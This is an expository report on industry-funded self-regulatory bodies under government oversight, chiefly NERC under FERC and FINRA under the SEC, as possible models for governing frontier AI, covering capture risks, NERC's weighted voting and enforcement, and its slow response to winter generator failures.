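# Industry-funded standards bodies under government oversight as a model for AI safety: precedents from electricity and medicine

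## What it means for an industry to write its own rules under government oversight

In several American industries, a private body writes the technical rules, the companies bound by those rules fund it, and a public agency supervises it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does this for the power grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does it for stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Lawyers and economists call such bodies self-regulatory organisations (SROs), meaning private bodies, run or funded by an industry, that make and enforce rules for their members. Many of the rules are standards, which are written technical requirements that an inspector can use to check a product or a firm's conduct.

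Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, a survey of the legal and economic literature, explains that the term implies a collective constraint, in which a group holds its members to rules they would not have followed if each had simply responded to the market. A company that sets its own internal quality targets is therefore not self-regulating in the legal sense. How firmly the group can hold its members to the rules often depends on a legal backstop, the statute or public power that makes a private body's rules binding or that takes over when the body fails.

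### Four arrangements

Ogus places self-regulation on two scales. The first measures independence from government, and ranges from rules a trade makes without government involvement to rules that a minister or public authority has to approve. The second measures legal force, and ranges from rules that firms follow only if they wish, through rules enforced by ostracism from other firms, to rules backed by legal penalties. Four arrangements on these scales are most relevant to this report.

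A purely voluntary code has no legal backstop. The American chemical industry's trade association launched one, Responsible Care, in 1989. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes it as a response to negative public perception of the industry. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems in use, lists reputation, contracts and pressure between firms as the means of enforcing such codes.

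When a government adopts a private standard, a private body still writes the rules, but the pressure to comply comes from the government. Mueller and Yoo (2025) stress in *Taking Standards Seriously* that standards organisations' documents are voluntary, and that firms adopt them mainly because the market rewards it. That changes when a government writes a standard into law or makes it a condition of payment. The European Union's AI Act, for example, leaves technical standard-setting to private bodies whose participants come mostly from industry (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

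An SRO with statutory powers can itself compel firms. For example, a brokerage firm cannot trade securities for customers unless it belongs to FINRA. American stock dealers adopted this arrangement after trying a weaker one. The SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation*, a 2004 review of the system, recounts that dealers whose reputation the 1929 crash had ruined formed a committee in 1933 to issue best practices, then replaced it in 1936 with a voluntary national association. After a few years, the SEC and the leading investment bankers generally agreed that an association could not regulate dealers effectively without official legal status. Congress provided that status in the Maloney Act of 1938.

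Finally, a public agency can write the rules itself and enforce them with its own inspectors, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does for aircraft. Companies may lobby and comment, but they do not write the rules.

The choice between these arrangements became a practical one for AI in 2026. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that a federally overseen standards body modelled on FINRA should test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models then available, before release. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred an agency like the FAA with the power to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By mid-September OpenAI was saying that it, Anthropic and Google were working on Hassabis's idea. Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group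 Takes Shape* reported that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), a draft White House order that would have supplied the oversight had failed to win enough support inside the administration. The plan had moved a good way from a supervised SRO towards a voluntary code. Six companies also signed White House commitments in September, which Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* classes as self-regulation.

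### The case for a supervised private body

Economists treat delegation largely as a question of cost. Once a legislature has decided to regulate an activity, Ogus argues, the industry's own body may be the cheapest regulator. Its staff know the trade, so they spend less on finding out what a sensible rule would be. Firms tend to trust them more than they trust government inspectors, which makes monitoring cheaper. Its procedures are less formal, so it can amend rules faster. The industry also pays the body's running costs, whereas taxpayers typically pay those of a public agency.

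Congress reasoned similarly about stockbrokers. In 1938 it warned that relying on government alone would mean more SEC branch offices, more public spending and a "minute, detailed, and rigid regulation of business conduct by law". In 1975 it conceded that the private bodies had not always performed up to expectations, but it kept them. Another reason, according to the SEC, is that a private body can require more of its members than the government does. The brokers' bodies hold their members to "just and equitable principles of trade", a wider duty than the SEC's own rules imposed.

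The way FINRA works gives some support to the argument from speed. Thomas, a Harvard law student who wants Congress to create an SRO for AI, describes two tracks. Minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Wholesale revisions go through public comment and prior approval, which often takes a few months. That is quick compared with legislation. But the speed comes from the SEC letting small changes take effect before it reviews them, and an agency that insisted on approving everything first would lose much of that speed.

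Industry funding is probably the strongest practical argument for this model. FINRA's $1.3 billion budget comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's. In *Why do we need self-regulatory organizations?*, Cook credits this funding with enabling FINRA or the SEC to examine every member firm at least once every four years, and he adds that predictable income makes longer-term investment easier. Cook was running FINRA when he wrote this and had an interest in defending it, though the frequency of examinations can be checked. A body funded by fees can also pay more than government pay scales allow. Thomas and Hassabis both emphasize this point, since people who can evaluate a frontier model command salaries that a federal agency would struggle to match, and large-scale testing also needs expensive computing.

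In theory, an industry can also have its own reasons to enforce rules against its members. When customers cannot judge quality before they buy, one bad supplier damages the reputation of all the others, so honest firms gain from catching cheats. Ogus reports a prediction from this work that self-regulation should be viable where monitoring is cheap, local markets are few and customers can easily switch supplier. The theory gives much less reason to expect protection for people who are not customers, because they have no purchase to withhold and the industry may not suffer for harming them.

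### The case against

Regulatory capture means that a rule-maker serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. In the economist George Stigler's classic account, regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that this tendency is stronger where technology moves fast, where firms know far more than their regulators and where a few firms hold most of the resources. Companies have to win influence over a public agency, but they have it from the start when the rule-making is delegated to them. Ogus quotes the economist John Kay as saying that "with self-regulation, regulatory capture is there from the outset".

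Thomas replies that every scheme faces capture, and that technology companies already shape policy through opaque lobbying, which a formal, public rule-making process would replace. This is a fair reply, but it depends on the process being open in practice and on an agency willing to say no. It also leaves aside the problem of having few members. The SEC worried in 2004 that private regulators were coming to depend on a shrinking group of large members, and cited one exchange, the NSX, that drew about 47% of its transaction charges in 2003 from a single firm. By Thomas's own estimate, an SRO for frontier AI would have perhaps a dozen members. Each would have outsized influence, and he accepts that independent directors and whistleblower protections would have to compensate for it.

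The complaint that researchers have studied longest is that self-regulation keeps out newcomers. A body that decides who may practise can limit entry and raise its members' incomes, and one that writes "quality" rules can ban advertising or cheaper business models. Studies that allowed for the cost of training still found strong evidence of excess earnings among eyeglass suppliers, dry cleaners, lawyers and dentists. The results were less conclusive for architects and some other medical professions, and one general study found a significant link between licensing and earnings in only about half of the systems it examined. The political scientist Barry Weingast also noted that many self-imposed restrictions seem to reduce members' profits, which is hard to explain if greed is the only motive. Nearly all of this evidence concerns professions that license individuals, so it bears less directly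 on a body that writes engineering standards for large companies.

The same complaint has surfaced in AI. The chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Thomas thinks the danger is smaller in AI than in stockbroking, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance adds little to that. But Cohere's complaint was about who gets to write the rules, which Thomas's argument about costs does not address.

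Theory and observation both suggest that self-regulatory organizations (SROs) penalise their members weakly. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, modelled an SRO that chooses how often to investigate its members for fraud and how heavily to punish them, and that acts only in the members' interest. It investigates less often than customers would want, which gives otherwise competitive firms some market power. When the government can also investigate, the SRO investigates more, but only just enough to keep the government out. A laboratory test, *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, found that participants behaved as the model predicts. Such an experiment can confirm that people respond to these incentives, but not that real SROs have them.

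On balance, the evidence indicates that private enforcement strengthens and weakens with the threat of government action, and that the benefit is lost if the industry does not believe the threat. An SEC inquiry into the securities industry from 1961 to 1963 concluded that self-regulatory organizations (SROs) naturally tend to protect member firms and seem to falter without the "pointed stimuli" of a vigilant SEC. Research surveyed by Ogus on advertising and commodity exchanges found that private regulators became aggressive only when they thought a public agency might step in. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, based on the chemical industry's code, which had neither outside certification nor penalties for poor performance until 2002. Silvester van Koten, however, calls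 the overall performance of SROs mixed and notes some research suggesting that in certain settings an agency need not supervise the SRO itself.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which proposes licensed private regulators competing under government oversight, objects that plain self-regulation has no formal or transparent accountability to a political authority. Legal scholars add that a body that makes rules, interprets them, judges offenders and punishes them combines powers that constitutions usually separate. The standard remedy is supervision by a government agency, but the agency knows less than the body it supervises, and that body can withhold information that might lead to rules its members dislike. Graham Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, concludes from finance that self-regulatory organizations can fill a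 narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

Ogus describes two designs meant to avoid these difficulties. Governments could license several self-regulatory organizations in one industry and let them compete. This removes the monopoly but encourages them to lower their standards if customers cannot tell a strict certificate from a lax one. Alternatively, an agency could negotiate a separate set of rules with each firm and enforce them itself, a model that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite call "enforced self-regulation". This model is expensive to administer, so it suits only large firms that need different rules.

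### Seven questions to ask of any such body

Most of these arguments depend on how the body is designed. A body with independent directors and compulsory membership may succeed where one without them fails, although both call themselves self-regulatory. Seven questions show how such bodies differ.

1. Who writes the rules? Members may draft them alone or share the work with outsiders. The SEC currently requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.
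2. Who approves them? An agency may have to consent before a rule takes effect, may only be able to reverse it afterwards, or may have no say.
3. Who pays, and does the money come from many firms or from a few that the body cannot afford to offend?
4. Who must obey? A code that binds only volunteers misses the firms most likely to cause trouble, and its members can leave.
5. Who inspects? It may be the body's own staff, a public agency, hired auditors or the firms themselves.
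6. Who punishes, and how severely? Sanctions run from embarrassment to fines to a permanent bar from the trade.
7. Who can overrule the body? A broker whom FINRA has punished can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and at last to a federal court.

Of the two main American precedents, NERC fits the phrase "industry-funded and under government oversight" much better. The electricity industry pays for it, a statute gives it its powers, and FERC must approve each of its standards. The phrase only partly describes the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US association of physicians. Doctors are free not to join it, and no agency supervises it as FERC supervises NERC. The AMA's standards bind mostly because governments and insurers have chosen to adopt them, so a government that dislikes one has to stop using it or write a replacement.

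## How the electricity reliability body writes and enforces its standards

### From a voluntary council to a body with legal force

On 9 November 1965 a wrongly set relay near Niagara Falls disconnected a transmission line, and the failure spread until about 30 million people in Ontario and the north-eastern United States lost power. Federal officials proposed a law that would have given the government authority over grid reliability. The utilities preferred to organise themselves, and in 1968 they founded the National Electric Reliability Council, the forerunner of today's NERC. The council's engineers wrote operating policies for the high-voltage network. The council could not fine utilities that broke these policies, but utilities followed them because neighbouring utilities expected it.

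Peer pressure had a real basis because each utility had reason to care how the others behaved. When a line fails in one company's territory, its load shifts at once onto other lines, including those of neighbouring companies. But each utility also saved money by postponing its own maintenance or training, and those savings became more tempting as wholesale electricity markets opened to competition in the 1990s. Members of Congress drafted bills for a compulsory system from 1998 onwards. The *National Electricity Reliability Act*, one of these bills, was introduced in 2001 and provided for an "electric reliability organization" under government oversight. None became law until after a second great blackout.

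That blackout began in Ohio on 14 August 2003. Shortly after 2 p.m. the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, a local utility, failed without the operators noticing. Between about 3.05 and 3.41 p.m. three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees that it had let grow too tall, and shut down. The regional coordinator, whose job was to watch the wider network, had no working real-time model to reveal the danger. Soon after 4 p.m. the overload spread out of Ohio, and within minutes about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power.

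A joint American and Canadian task force traced the blackout to poor tree-cutting, operators who did not know the state of their system, and weak support from the coordinator. It found that FirstEnergy and the coordinator broke several of NERC's policies. For example, after losing its first line, FirstEnergy did not return its system to a safe condition within the 30 minutes that NERC allowed, and it did not warn its neighbours. NERC could not impose penalties for any of these violations. The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was that governments should make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties for breaking them.

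In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section directs the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one private "Electric Reliability Organization" that writes and enforces standards under FERC's review, rather than having FERC write them itself. Christopher Covino, in an article for the policy institute CEPA, has recommended copying this arrangement for AI. To be certified under section 215, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, the organisation must be independent of the companies that use, own and operate the grid, yet give them fair representation in choosing its directors. It must also spread its charges equitably among electricity users, punish violations through impartial procedures, and give notice and an opportunity for public comment when it develops standards. Under the section, the organisation is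 not a department, agency or instrumentality of the United States government.

FERC issued its conditions for applicants on 3 February 2006 in Order 672, *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006), and certified NERC that July. Parties continued to dispute voting rights, funding and who would review settlements with violators. In October, FERC (2006) largely rejected the objections and accepted NERC's revised bylaws. In March 2007, in Order 693, FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted. It ordered improvements to 56 of those 83 and held back the remaining 24 submissions until NERC supplied more information. The approved standards became mandatory on 18 June 2007, almost four years after the blackout.

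Much of the first set of mandatory standards restated the old voluntary policies, so NERC did not have to write a new rulebook and set up a system of penalties at the same time. Its engineers had been writing and testing such rules for nearly forty years before Congress gave them legal force.

Congress also limited the new powers to the bulk-power system, meaning the high-voltage network and the generation needed to keep it stable. They do not cover local distribution, and they do not apply in Alaska or Hawaii. Neither NERC nor FERC can use section 215 to order anyone to build a power station or a transmission line. States may still act to keep electricity reliable as long as their actions do not contradict a federal standard, and New York may impose stricter rules within its borders if those rules do not make the grid less reliable elsewhere.

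### One standard from request to filing

The rules that NERC drafted in 2026 for "computational loads" (data centres, AI facilities and cryptocurrency mines) are an example of the process working against a deadline. Grid engineers worry about these loads because many can stop drawing power at the same moment. A fault on a transmission line makes the voltage dip for a fraction of a second until protective equipment isolates the fault, and some data centres respond by cutting their demand. On 22 July 2026, about 3.8 gigawatts of data-centre demand disappeared from the utility Dominion's system in this way, according to *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a briefing from the Texas grid operator ERCOT. The original fault had cleared as it should, but generators were suddenly producing power that nobody was using, and a surplus can destabilise a network just as a shortage can.

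Any person or organisation may ask NERC for a new standard by submitting a Standard Authorization Request, a form describing the project's scope and benefit to reliability. Under NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023), the Standards Committee, an elected body that manages the process, may accept the request, return it for more work, delay it, or reject it, giving written reasons within ten days. The request on computational loads was dated 20 February 2026, and the committee authorised it on 18 March. Two days later, NERC's chief executive told FERC in a letter that NERC intended to file the first standards by the end of the year.

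FERC liked the plan but said it wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". On 16 July it issued *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order that made NERC's own target of 31 December a legal deadline. FERC also told NERC to submit, by 1 March 2027, a plan for further standards.

The Standards Committee appoints a drafting team of experts from the regulated industry to write each standard. NERC supplies lawyers, technical writers and project managers from its staff, who advise the team but have no vote on it. The committee may reject a team's work, or disband a team that is too slow or has ignored a regulator's instruction, but it may not tell the team to change the technical content.

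Each requirement must be measurable and material to reliability. NERC distinguishes requirements that specify a result observable on the grid, an action that reduces a stated risk, or a capability. The August drafts for data centres mainly required actions and capabilities. The owner of a computing site would have to supply data for computer models of the grid and update them at least every 13 months. The owner would also have to obey operating instructions from grid operators, keep a working line of communication with them, and install instruments that record what happens during a disturbance.

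The drafts contained no rule on how a site must behave when the voltage dips, even though FERC and NERC's board had both marked this "ride-through" issue as a high priority. According to Meier, the team set out to deliver what it could finish in 2026, so it reused language from existing standards and left out technical specifics on which practice was still changing. A separate request covering ride-through was still being prepared in August. To meet the deadline, the team wrote rules on data and procedure first and postponed the rule on the behaviour causing the alarm. This order may be sensible, since engineers need recordings and models before they can set a good limit, but it also means that meeting a deadline is weak evidence that a body has dealt with the risk.

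**Comment and ballot.** The manual provides for a first comment period of at least 45 days. Voters join a pool for that standard during the first 30 days and vote during the last ten. NERC shortened the period to 30 days for the data-centre drafts, with voting from 9 September and the period ending on 18 September, according to its *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026). The drafting team normally has to answer all written comments, though it may do so in summary. If the team makes significant changes, it holds another ballot after a further comment period, which lasts 30 days the first time and 20 days after that. The manual doesn't limit the number of rounds, but the Standards Committee can end a project that is making no progress.

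The standards passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). The version that passed would apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*).

NERC's Board of Trustees then adopts or rejects the standard. It may not edit the text, and it must give reasons for a rejection. NERC's staff file an adopted standard with FERC and with the Canadian authorities that recognise NERC. No company has to comply until FERC approves the standard. According to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, the data-centre proposal reached FERC in November, about eight months after the committee authorised the work.

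NERC keeps a register of the organisations that must obey its standards. To cover the owners and operators of computing sites, it had to propose new entries, which FERC must also approve. A commentary in the National Law Review suggests that this may be FERC's first effort to put a class of electricity consumers directly under reliability duties. NERC and FERC could extend the rules to a new kind of company without a new law because Congress wrote Section 215 broadly, and it has covered "all users, owners and operators" of the bulk-power system since 2005.

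### How the weighted vote works

NERC sorts its voters into ten segments: transmission owners, regional grid operators, load-serving entities (the companies that supply customers), utilities that depend on others' transmission lines, generators, brokers and marketers, large customers, small customers, government bodies, and regional reliability organisations. A standard passes if at least 75% of the members of the ballot pool return a ballot and at least two-thirds of the weighted vote is in favour.

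For each segment, NERC divides the votes in favour by the total votes for and against. It then takes a weighted average of these fractions. Every segment with ten or more voters has a weight of 1, so a segment with 200 voters counts no more than a segment with ten. A smaller segment has a weight of one-tenth per voter, so that two or three companies cannot exercise the weight of a whole segment.

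Negative votes without a comment and all abstentions count towards the quorum but not the result, so opponents must explain their objections for their votes to affect it.

NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) applies the formula to an invented ballot:

| Segment | For | Against | Fraction in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 200 | 40 | 0.833 |
| Regional grid operators | 8 | 2 | 0.800 |
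| Load-serving entities | 60 | 35 | 0.632 |
| Transmission-dependent utilities | 50 | 20 | 0.714 |
| Generators | 7 | 10 | 0.412 |
| Brokers and marketers | 6 | 4 | 0.600 |
| Large customers | 0 | 0 | not counted |
| Small customers | 0 | 0 | not counted |
| Government bodies | 8 | 2 | 0.800 |
| Regional reliability organisations | 7 | 3 | 0.700 |
| Total | 346 | 116 | 5.491 |

Of the 496 members of the pool, 480 (96.8%) returned a ballot, comfortably meeting the quorum. The fractions from the eight segments that voted add up to 5.491, so the weighted result is 5.491 ÷ 8, or 68.6%, and the standard passes by about two percentage points. A simple count would have given 346 votes in favor out of 462, or 74.9%, because the transmission owners were a large group and strongly favored the standard.

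If the two biggest groups among the same 462 voters, all 240 transmission owners and all 95 load-serving entities, voted in favour and everyone else voted against, the standard would have 335 votes, or 72.5% of the total. That would comfortably win a simple two-thirds vote. Under NERC's formula, however, the standard would win only two of the eight segments, or 25%, and fail by a wide margin.

The formula also prevents any single segment from blocking a standard. If one of the eight segments votes unanimously against a standard and the other seven vote unanimously for it, the standard passes with 87.5%. With two segments opposed, it still passes with 75%. With three opposed, it gets 62.5% and fails. When all ten segments vote at full weight, four must unanimously oppose a standard to block it.

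This formula protects small groups from large ones, but it protects less against common ownership. NERC allows each company and its affiliates one vote per segment, so a corporate group that owns transmission lines, power stations, a supply business and a trading arm can vote in four segments. If such groups dominated those four segments and agreed with each other, they could block any standard. The formula also can't help people who do not take part. In NERC's hypothetical ballot, no one in either customer segment voted for or against, so both segments dropped out of the calculation and the other segments' shares grew.

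Low turnout can also defeat a popular standard. In NERC's second example, the weighted vote is 83.1% in favour, but the standard fails for lack of a quorum because only 177 of the 275 members return a ballot. In a real vote in July 2026, a revised standard on how wind, solar and battery equipment should behave during disturbances passed with 88.12%, well above the approval threshold. The New York State Reliability Council voted against it, according to the council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026).

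According to Texas RE (2026), the regional body for Texas, NERC held a ballot in October 2026 on reforms that are meant to speed up the drafting of standards and would retire the Standards Committee.

### What FERC can and cannot do

FERC approves a standard if it finds the standard just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest. If it rejects all or part of a standard, it must send the standard back to NERC for further consideration. FERC may also order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter, either on its own initiative or after a complaint, and may set a deadline, as it did for data centres. It can approve a standard and order improvements to it at the same time, which in 2007 allowed it to put an imperfect first set of rules into force without waiting for better ones.

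Section 215 gives FERC no power to write the text of a standard. If the commissioners are dissatisfied, they can only describe the problem and wait for NERC to propose a solution. NERC also has no fast track like FINRA's for minor changes, because FERC must approve every new or modified standard before it takes effect.

Congress also required FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's expertise on the technical content of a standard, which means FERC must take NERC's engineering judgement seriously but may still disagree. Congress told FERC not to defer at all on a standard's effect on competition. The distinction exists because engineers employed by grid companies draft the standards. They probably know better than the commissioners how a relay should behave, but they are poor judges of whether a rule burdens their employers' rivals.

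FERC could order a standard on a subject, but the industry still had to approve it by a two-thirds vote, so companies could obstruct the order by voting no. In 2010 FERC told NERC to close this gap, and NERC added section 321 to its Rules of Procedure. When a ballot fails on a matter that FERC has ordered, the board can send the draft back with instructions and call a new vote. The board may then adopt the draft if it receives at least 60% of the weighted vote, rather than two-thirds. The board can also have a new draft prepared and file it without the industry's approval. RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard* reported that the board invoked section 321 to send a winter standard to FERC.

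Even when nobody uses it, Section 321 gives companies more reason to negotiate over a standard's text than to vote it down, because they know the board can act without them. But the power applies only where a regulator has given an order. If the industry rejects a standard that FERC has not asked for, the rejection holds until FERC orders one.

FERC also has powers over NERC itself. NERC needs FERC's approval to change its own rules, including those on voting, and FERC can propose changes of its own. NERC must submit an assessment of its performance to FERC every five years. In extreme cases, FERC can fine NERC or withdraw its certificate. Withdrawal would be difficult because no other organisation is ready to take over. FERC's everyday supervision consists of orders, deadlines and refusals.

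### The board, the regions and the levy

A committee of members, with seats for the different parts of the industry and for customers and governments, elects NERC's trustees. The industry therefore chooses its own supervisors, but the trustees may not have ties to the companies that the standards bind. Different people decide on a standard at each stage. Industry engineers draft it, industry voters approve it, independent trustees adopt it and public officials make it binding. For example, the agenda for one board meeting in mid-2026 listed standards on event reporting, physical security and the monitoring of internal computer networks for adoption (NERC, 2026).

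The board's independence matters most where members' interests conflict with the public's. When drafters write a standard, they also rate how much risk each violation would create and how severe different degrees of violation are. NERC uses these ratings to set penalties. The industry votes on the ratings only in a non-binding poll, and the board decides them, so companies cannot use their votes to lower the ratings for their own violations.

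Six regional entities, such as Texas RE and the Midwest Reliability Organization, handle most of the daily contact with companies. NERC delegates enforcement to them under agreements that FERC must approve. Each must have an independent board, a board balanced between different interests, or a mixture of the two. Regional entities can also propose standards for their own areas, and these proposals are presumed reasonable if the entity covers a whole interconnection, an area whose power systems run in step with each other. Regional staff know the local grid, which helps because a network in the desert has different problems from one in New England. But the staff who inspect a utility may work for an entity with utility executives on its board, which makes it less independent than NERC.

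Congress gave NERC a source of income that its members cannot withhold. Each year NERC and the regional entities draw up budgets and submit them to FERC. After FERC approves them, NERC divides the cost among the companies that supply electricity, in proportion to the energy their customers use, and the companies pass the cost on in customers' bills. The aluminium producer Alcoa, whose smelters use a lot of power, challenged this formula, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld FERC's approval in 2009.

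NERC's own budget passed 100 million dollars a year in the mid-2020s, a small fraction of FINRA's. According to the American Public Power Association, the combined budget for NERC, the regional entities and a western advisory body rose by 5.2% for 2026, and the charges on electricity suppliers rose by 6.9%. Because the levy is compulsory and thousands of organisations share it, no company can threaten to withdraw its funding. FERC reviews the budget each year, which gives the government influence over how many inspectors and engineers NERC can hire. A hostile or thrifty commission could weaken enforcement by cutting the budget, even if it left the standards unchanged.

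### Audits and penalties

To check compliance, the regional entities audit the organisations that run the grid in real time at least once every three years, and choose when to audit others according to the risk they pose. They also carry out spot checks, require companies to certify their own compliance and investigate after serious disturbances. Most of the violations that come to light are self-reported, meaning that the company discovered and disclosed them itself.

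A high rate of self-reporting may mean that companies look hard for their own mistakes, since a company that reports and repairs a problem can expect a lighter penalty or none. It may also mean that inspectors seldom find what companies miss or hide. NERC has created simplified procedures for minor violations that record the problem and its repair without a fine, so that its staff can concentrate on serious violations.

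When a regional entity or NERC decides to penalize a company, the company is entitled to notice and an opportunity for a hearing. NERC then files the penalty and the record of the case with FERC. The penalty can take effect no earlier than the 31st day after the filing. Within 30 days the company may ask FERC to review it, and FERC may also open a review without being asked. A request for review does not suspend the penalty unless FERC orders a suspension. FERC can confirm, change or cancel the penalty, or return the case to NERC, and the company can appeal FERC's decision to a federal court.

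FERC can investigate and penalize violations of an approved standard without waiting for NERC to act, even when a company is only about to commit one. If NERC went easy on its members, FERC could therefore penalize them itself. That threat gives NERC a reason to investigate more often, as in the model by DeMarzo and colleagues.

In 2005 Congress set the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $1.5 million. Congress also required each penalty to be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and to take into account the company's efforts to correct it. NERC can restrict a company's activities as well as fine it, but a regulator can hardly order a large utility to stop operating while its customers need electricity.

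The best-known enforcement case is from January 2019, when NERC filed a penalty of 10 million dollars, its largest at the time for cybersecurity violations, against a group of affiliated utilities that had violated its cybersecurity standards 127 times. The regional entities judged 13 of the violations to be serious risks, 62 moderate and 52 minimal. They blamed the violations on weak involvement by management and poor coordination between departments. The companies settled and agreed to create a central compliance office and involve their senior executives more closely.

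The 10 million dollar fine was large for a self-regulatory body to impose on a member, but it was well below the legal maximum. Even at the original ceiling of 1 million dollars per violation per day, the 127 violations could have brought a fine of 127 million dollars if each had lasted only one day, and many had lasted for months. A large utility could bear the fine. Bad publicity might have hurt more, but NERC removed the companies' names from the published notice to avoid showing attackers where to look. In 2020 FERC and NERC stopped publishing the details of cybersecurity violations altogether. The reason is a good one, but customers and investors can no longer see which utilities broke the rules or judge whether the penalties were adequate.

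## How the electricity body performed: the winter power failures

NERC can take a long time to turn a known danger into a binding rule, and the clearest example is cold weather. Power stations in the southern United States have frozen repeatedly, and after the worst failures investigators recorded the causes and how to prevent them. Many southern plants stand in the open air, because a building around the boiler would trap heat in summer. In a hard frost, water can freeze in the narrow pipes that carry pressure readings to the controls, and the plant may shut down because of a false reading. The usual remedies are insulation, electric heating cables and windbreaks.

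### The warning of 2011

Over two days during a winter storm in early February 2011, 193 generating units in the area managed by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, failed or lost output. At the lowest point, about a third of the Texas fleet was unavailable. ERCOT had entered the storm with 3,100 megawatts of reserves, above its minimum of 2,300, but these could not cover the losses. It avoided an uncontrolled collapse by cutting 4,000 megawatts of demand through rolling blackouts. About 4.4 million customers across the Southwest lost power at some point over three days.

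FERC and NERC staff investigated together. Their *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011) attributed 67% of the lost generation directly to the weather and at least another 12% indirectly. The companies had received accurate forecasts, and most said they had winter procedures in place.

The investigators also found that plants had failed in a similar way during a freeze in 1989. The Texas utility regulator afterwards recommended winter preparations to generating companies, but the recommendations were not mandatory and companies gradually stopped following them. Many of the plants that failed in 1989 failed again in 2011. The investigators thought that in many cases the repairs "would not be unduly expensive". By August 2011, NERC had evidence that companies had stopped following voluntary recommendations, along with a diagnosis of the failures and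 a list of affordable remedies.

### How the first attempt ended

In September 2012 NERC's Standards Committee accepted a request for a winter standard and authorised a team to refine it. The team's five members came from power companies. One worked for Salt River Project, an Arizona utility that had cut power to about 65,000 customers in the 2011 storm. The team held meetings and calls for months, and more than 200 people joined its online seminar on 20 March 2013. A revised request was ready to go out for comment in early April.

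NERC's *Project 2013-01 Cold Weather Preparedness SAR Recommendation and Lessons Learned* (2013) records that on 2 April NERC's staff told the team considering a request for a cold-weather standard that two other NERC committees wanted the project stopped. As the team understood it, those committees believed the root cause of the 2011 failures was "not sharing institutional knowledge and business practices". They preferred a voluntary guideline on winter readiness, which one of them had approved a month earlier. The team recognised that most of the industry also opposed a standard, and in June it recommended that the Standards Committee reject the request. *FERC NERC report on 2018 cold snap finds mandatory generator standard needed* (Whieldon, 2019) describes NERC as dropping the idea in the face of industry pushback.

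The case for guidance was that plants differ in design and climate, and that NERC promised to review the guideline every year, which is easier than amending a standard. But the committees' diagnosis did not fit the evidence well, since Texas companies had been told what to do in 1989 and had let those measures lapse. The proposal never reached a ballot, so the weighted vote was never used. FERC could have revived the proposal at any time by ordering NERC to submit a winter standard, but for years it did not.

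### The failures of 2018, 2021 and 2022

Generators failed in the cold again in January 2014. Between 15 and 19 January 2018, 183 units in the south-central states failed, lost output or did not start, and about 14,000 megawatts of capacity became unavailable, according to NERC's *January 2018 South Central Cold Weather Event*. Grid operators asked customers to use less electricity, and the system kept running. But FERC (2019) reported that losing the largest remaining unit in the southern part of the Midwest operator's territory would have forced power cuts. In July 2019 FERC's staff, working with NERC's, concluded that guidance had not stopped the failures and recommended a mandatory standard.

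NERC was still working on a cold-weather standard when a much worse storm reached Texas in February 2021. For more than two days, ERCOT averaged 34,000 megawatts of generation out of service, nearly half of its record winter demand. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (FERC, NERC and Regional Entities, 2021) reports that operators in Texas and neighbouring states deliberately cut off 23,418 megawatts of demand, the largest such cut in American history. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died.

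Frozen equipment caused about 44% of the generator failures in 2021, and fuel problems caused about 31%. Most of the fuel problems involved natural gas, and the power cuts made them worse. Gas wells and processing plants need electricity, so cutting their power reduces the fuel that reaches power stations. American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* attributes 21.5% of the lost gas production to power losses at gas facilities, although fallen power lines caused some of those power losses. Investigators had described the same loop in 2011, when power cuts contributed to more than a quarter of the lost production in two Texas gas basins.

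In June 2021, NERC filed its first winter requirements, which required generating companies to have cold weather plans. They were in a revised emergency standard, EOP-011-2, and two companion standards. FERC later described them as a response to the inquiry into the 2021 storm, but that inquiry did not report until November, so the work must have begun with the 2019 recommendation. FERC approved the requirements in August 2021, and they took effect on 1 April 2023, as JD Supra notes.

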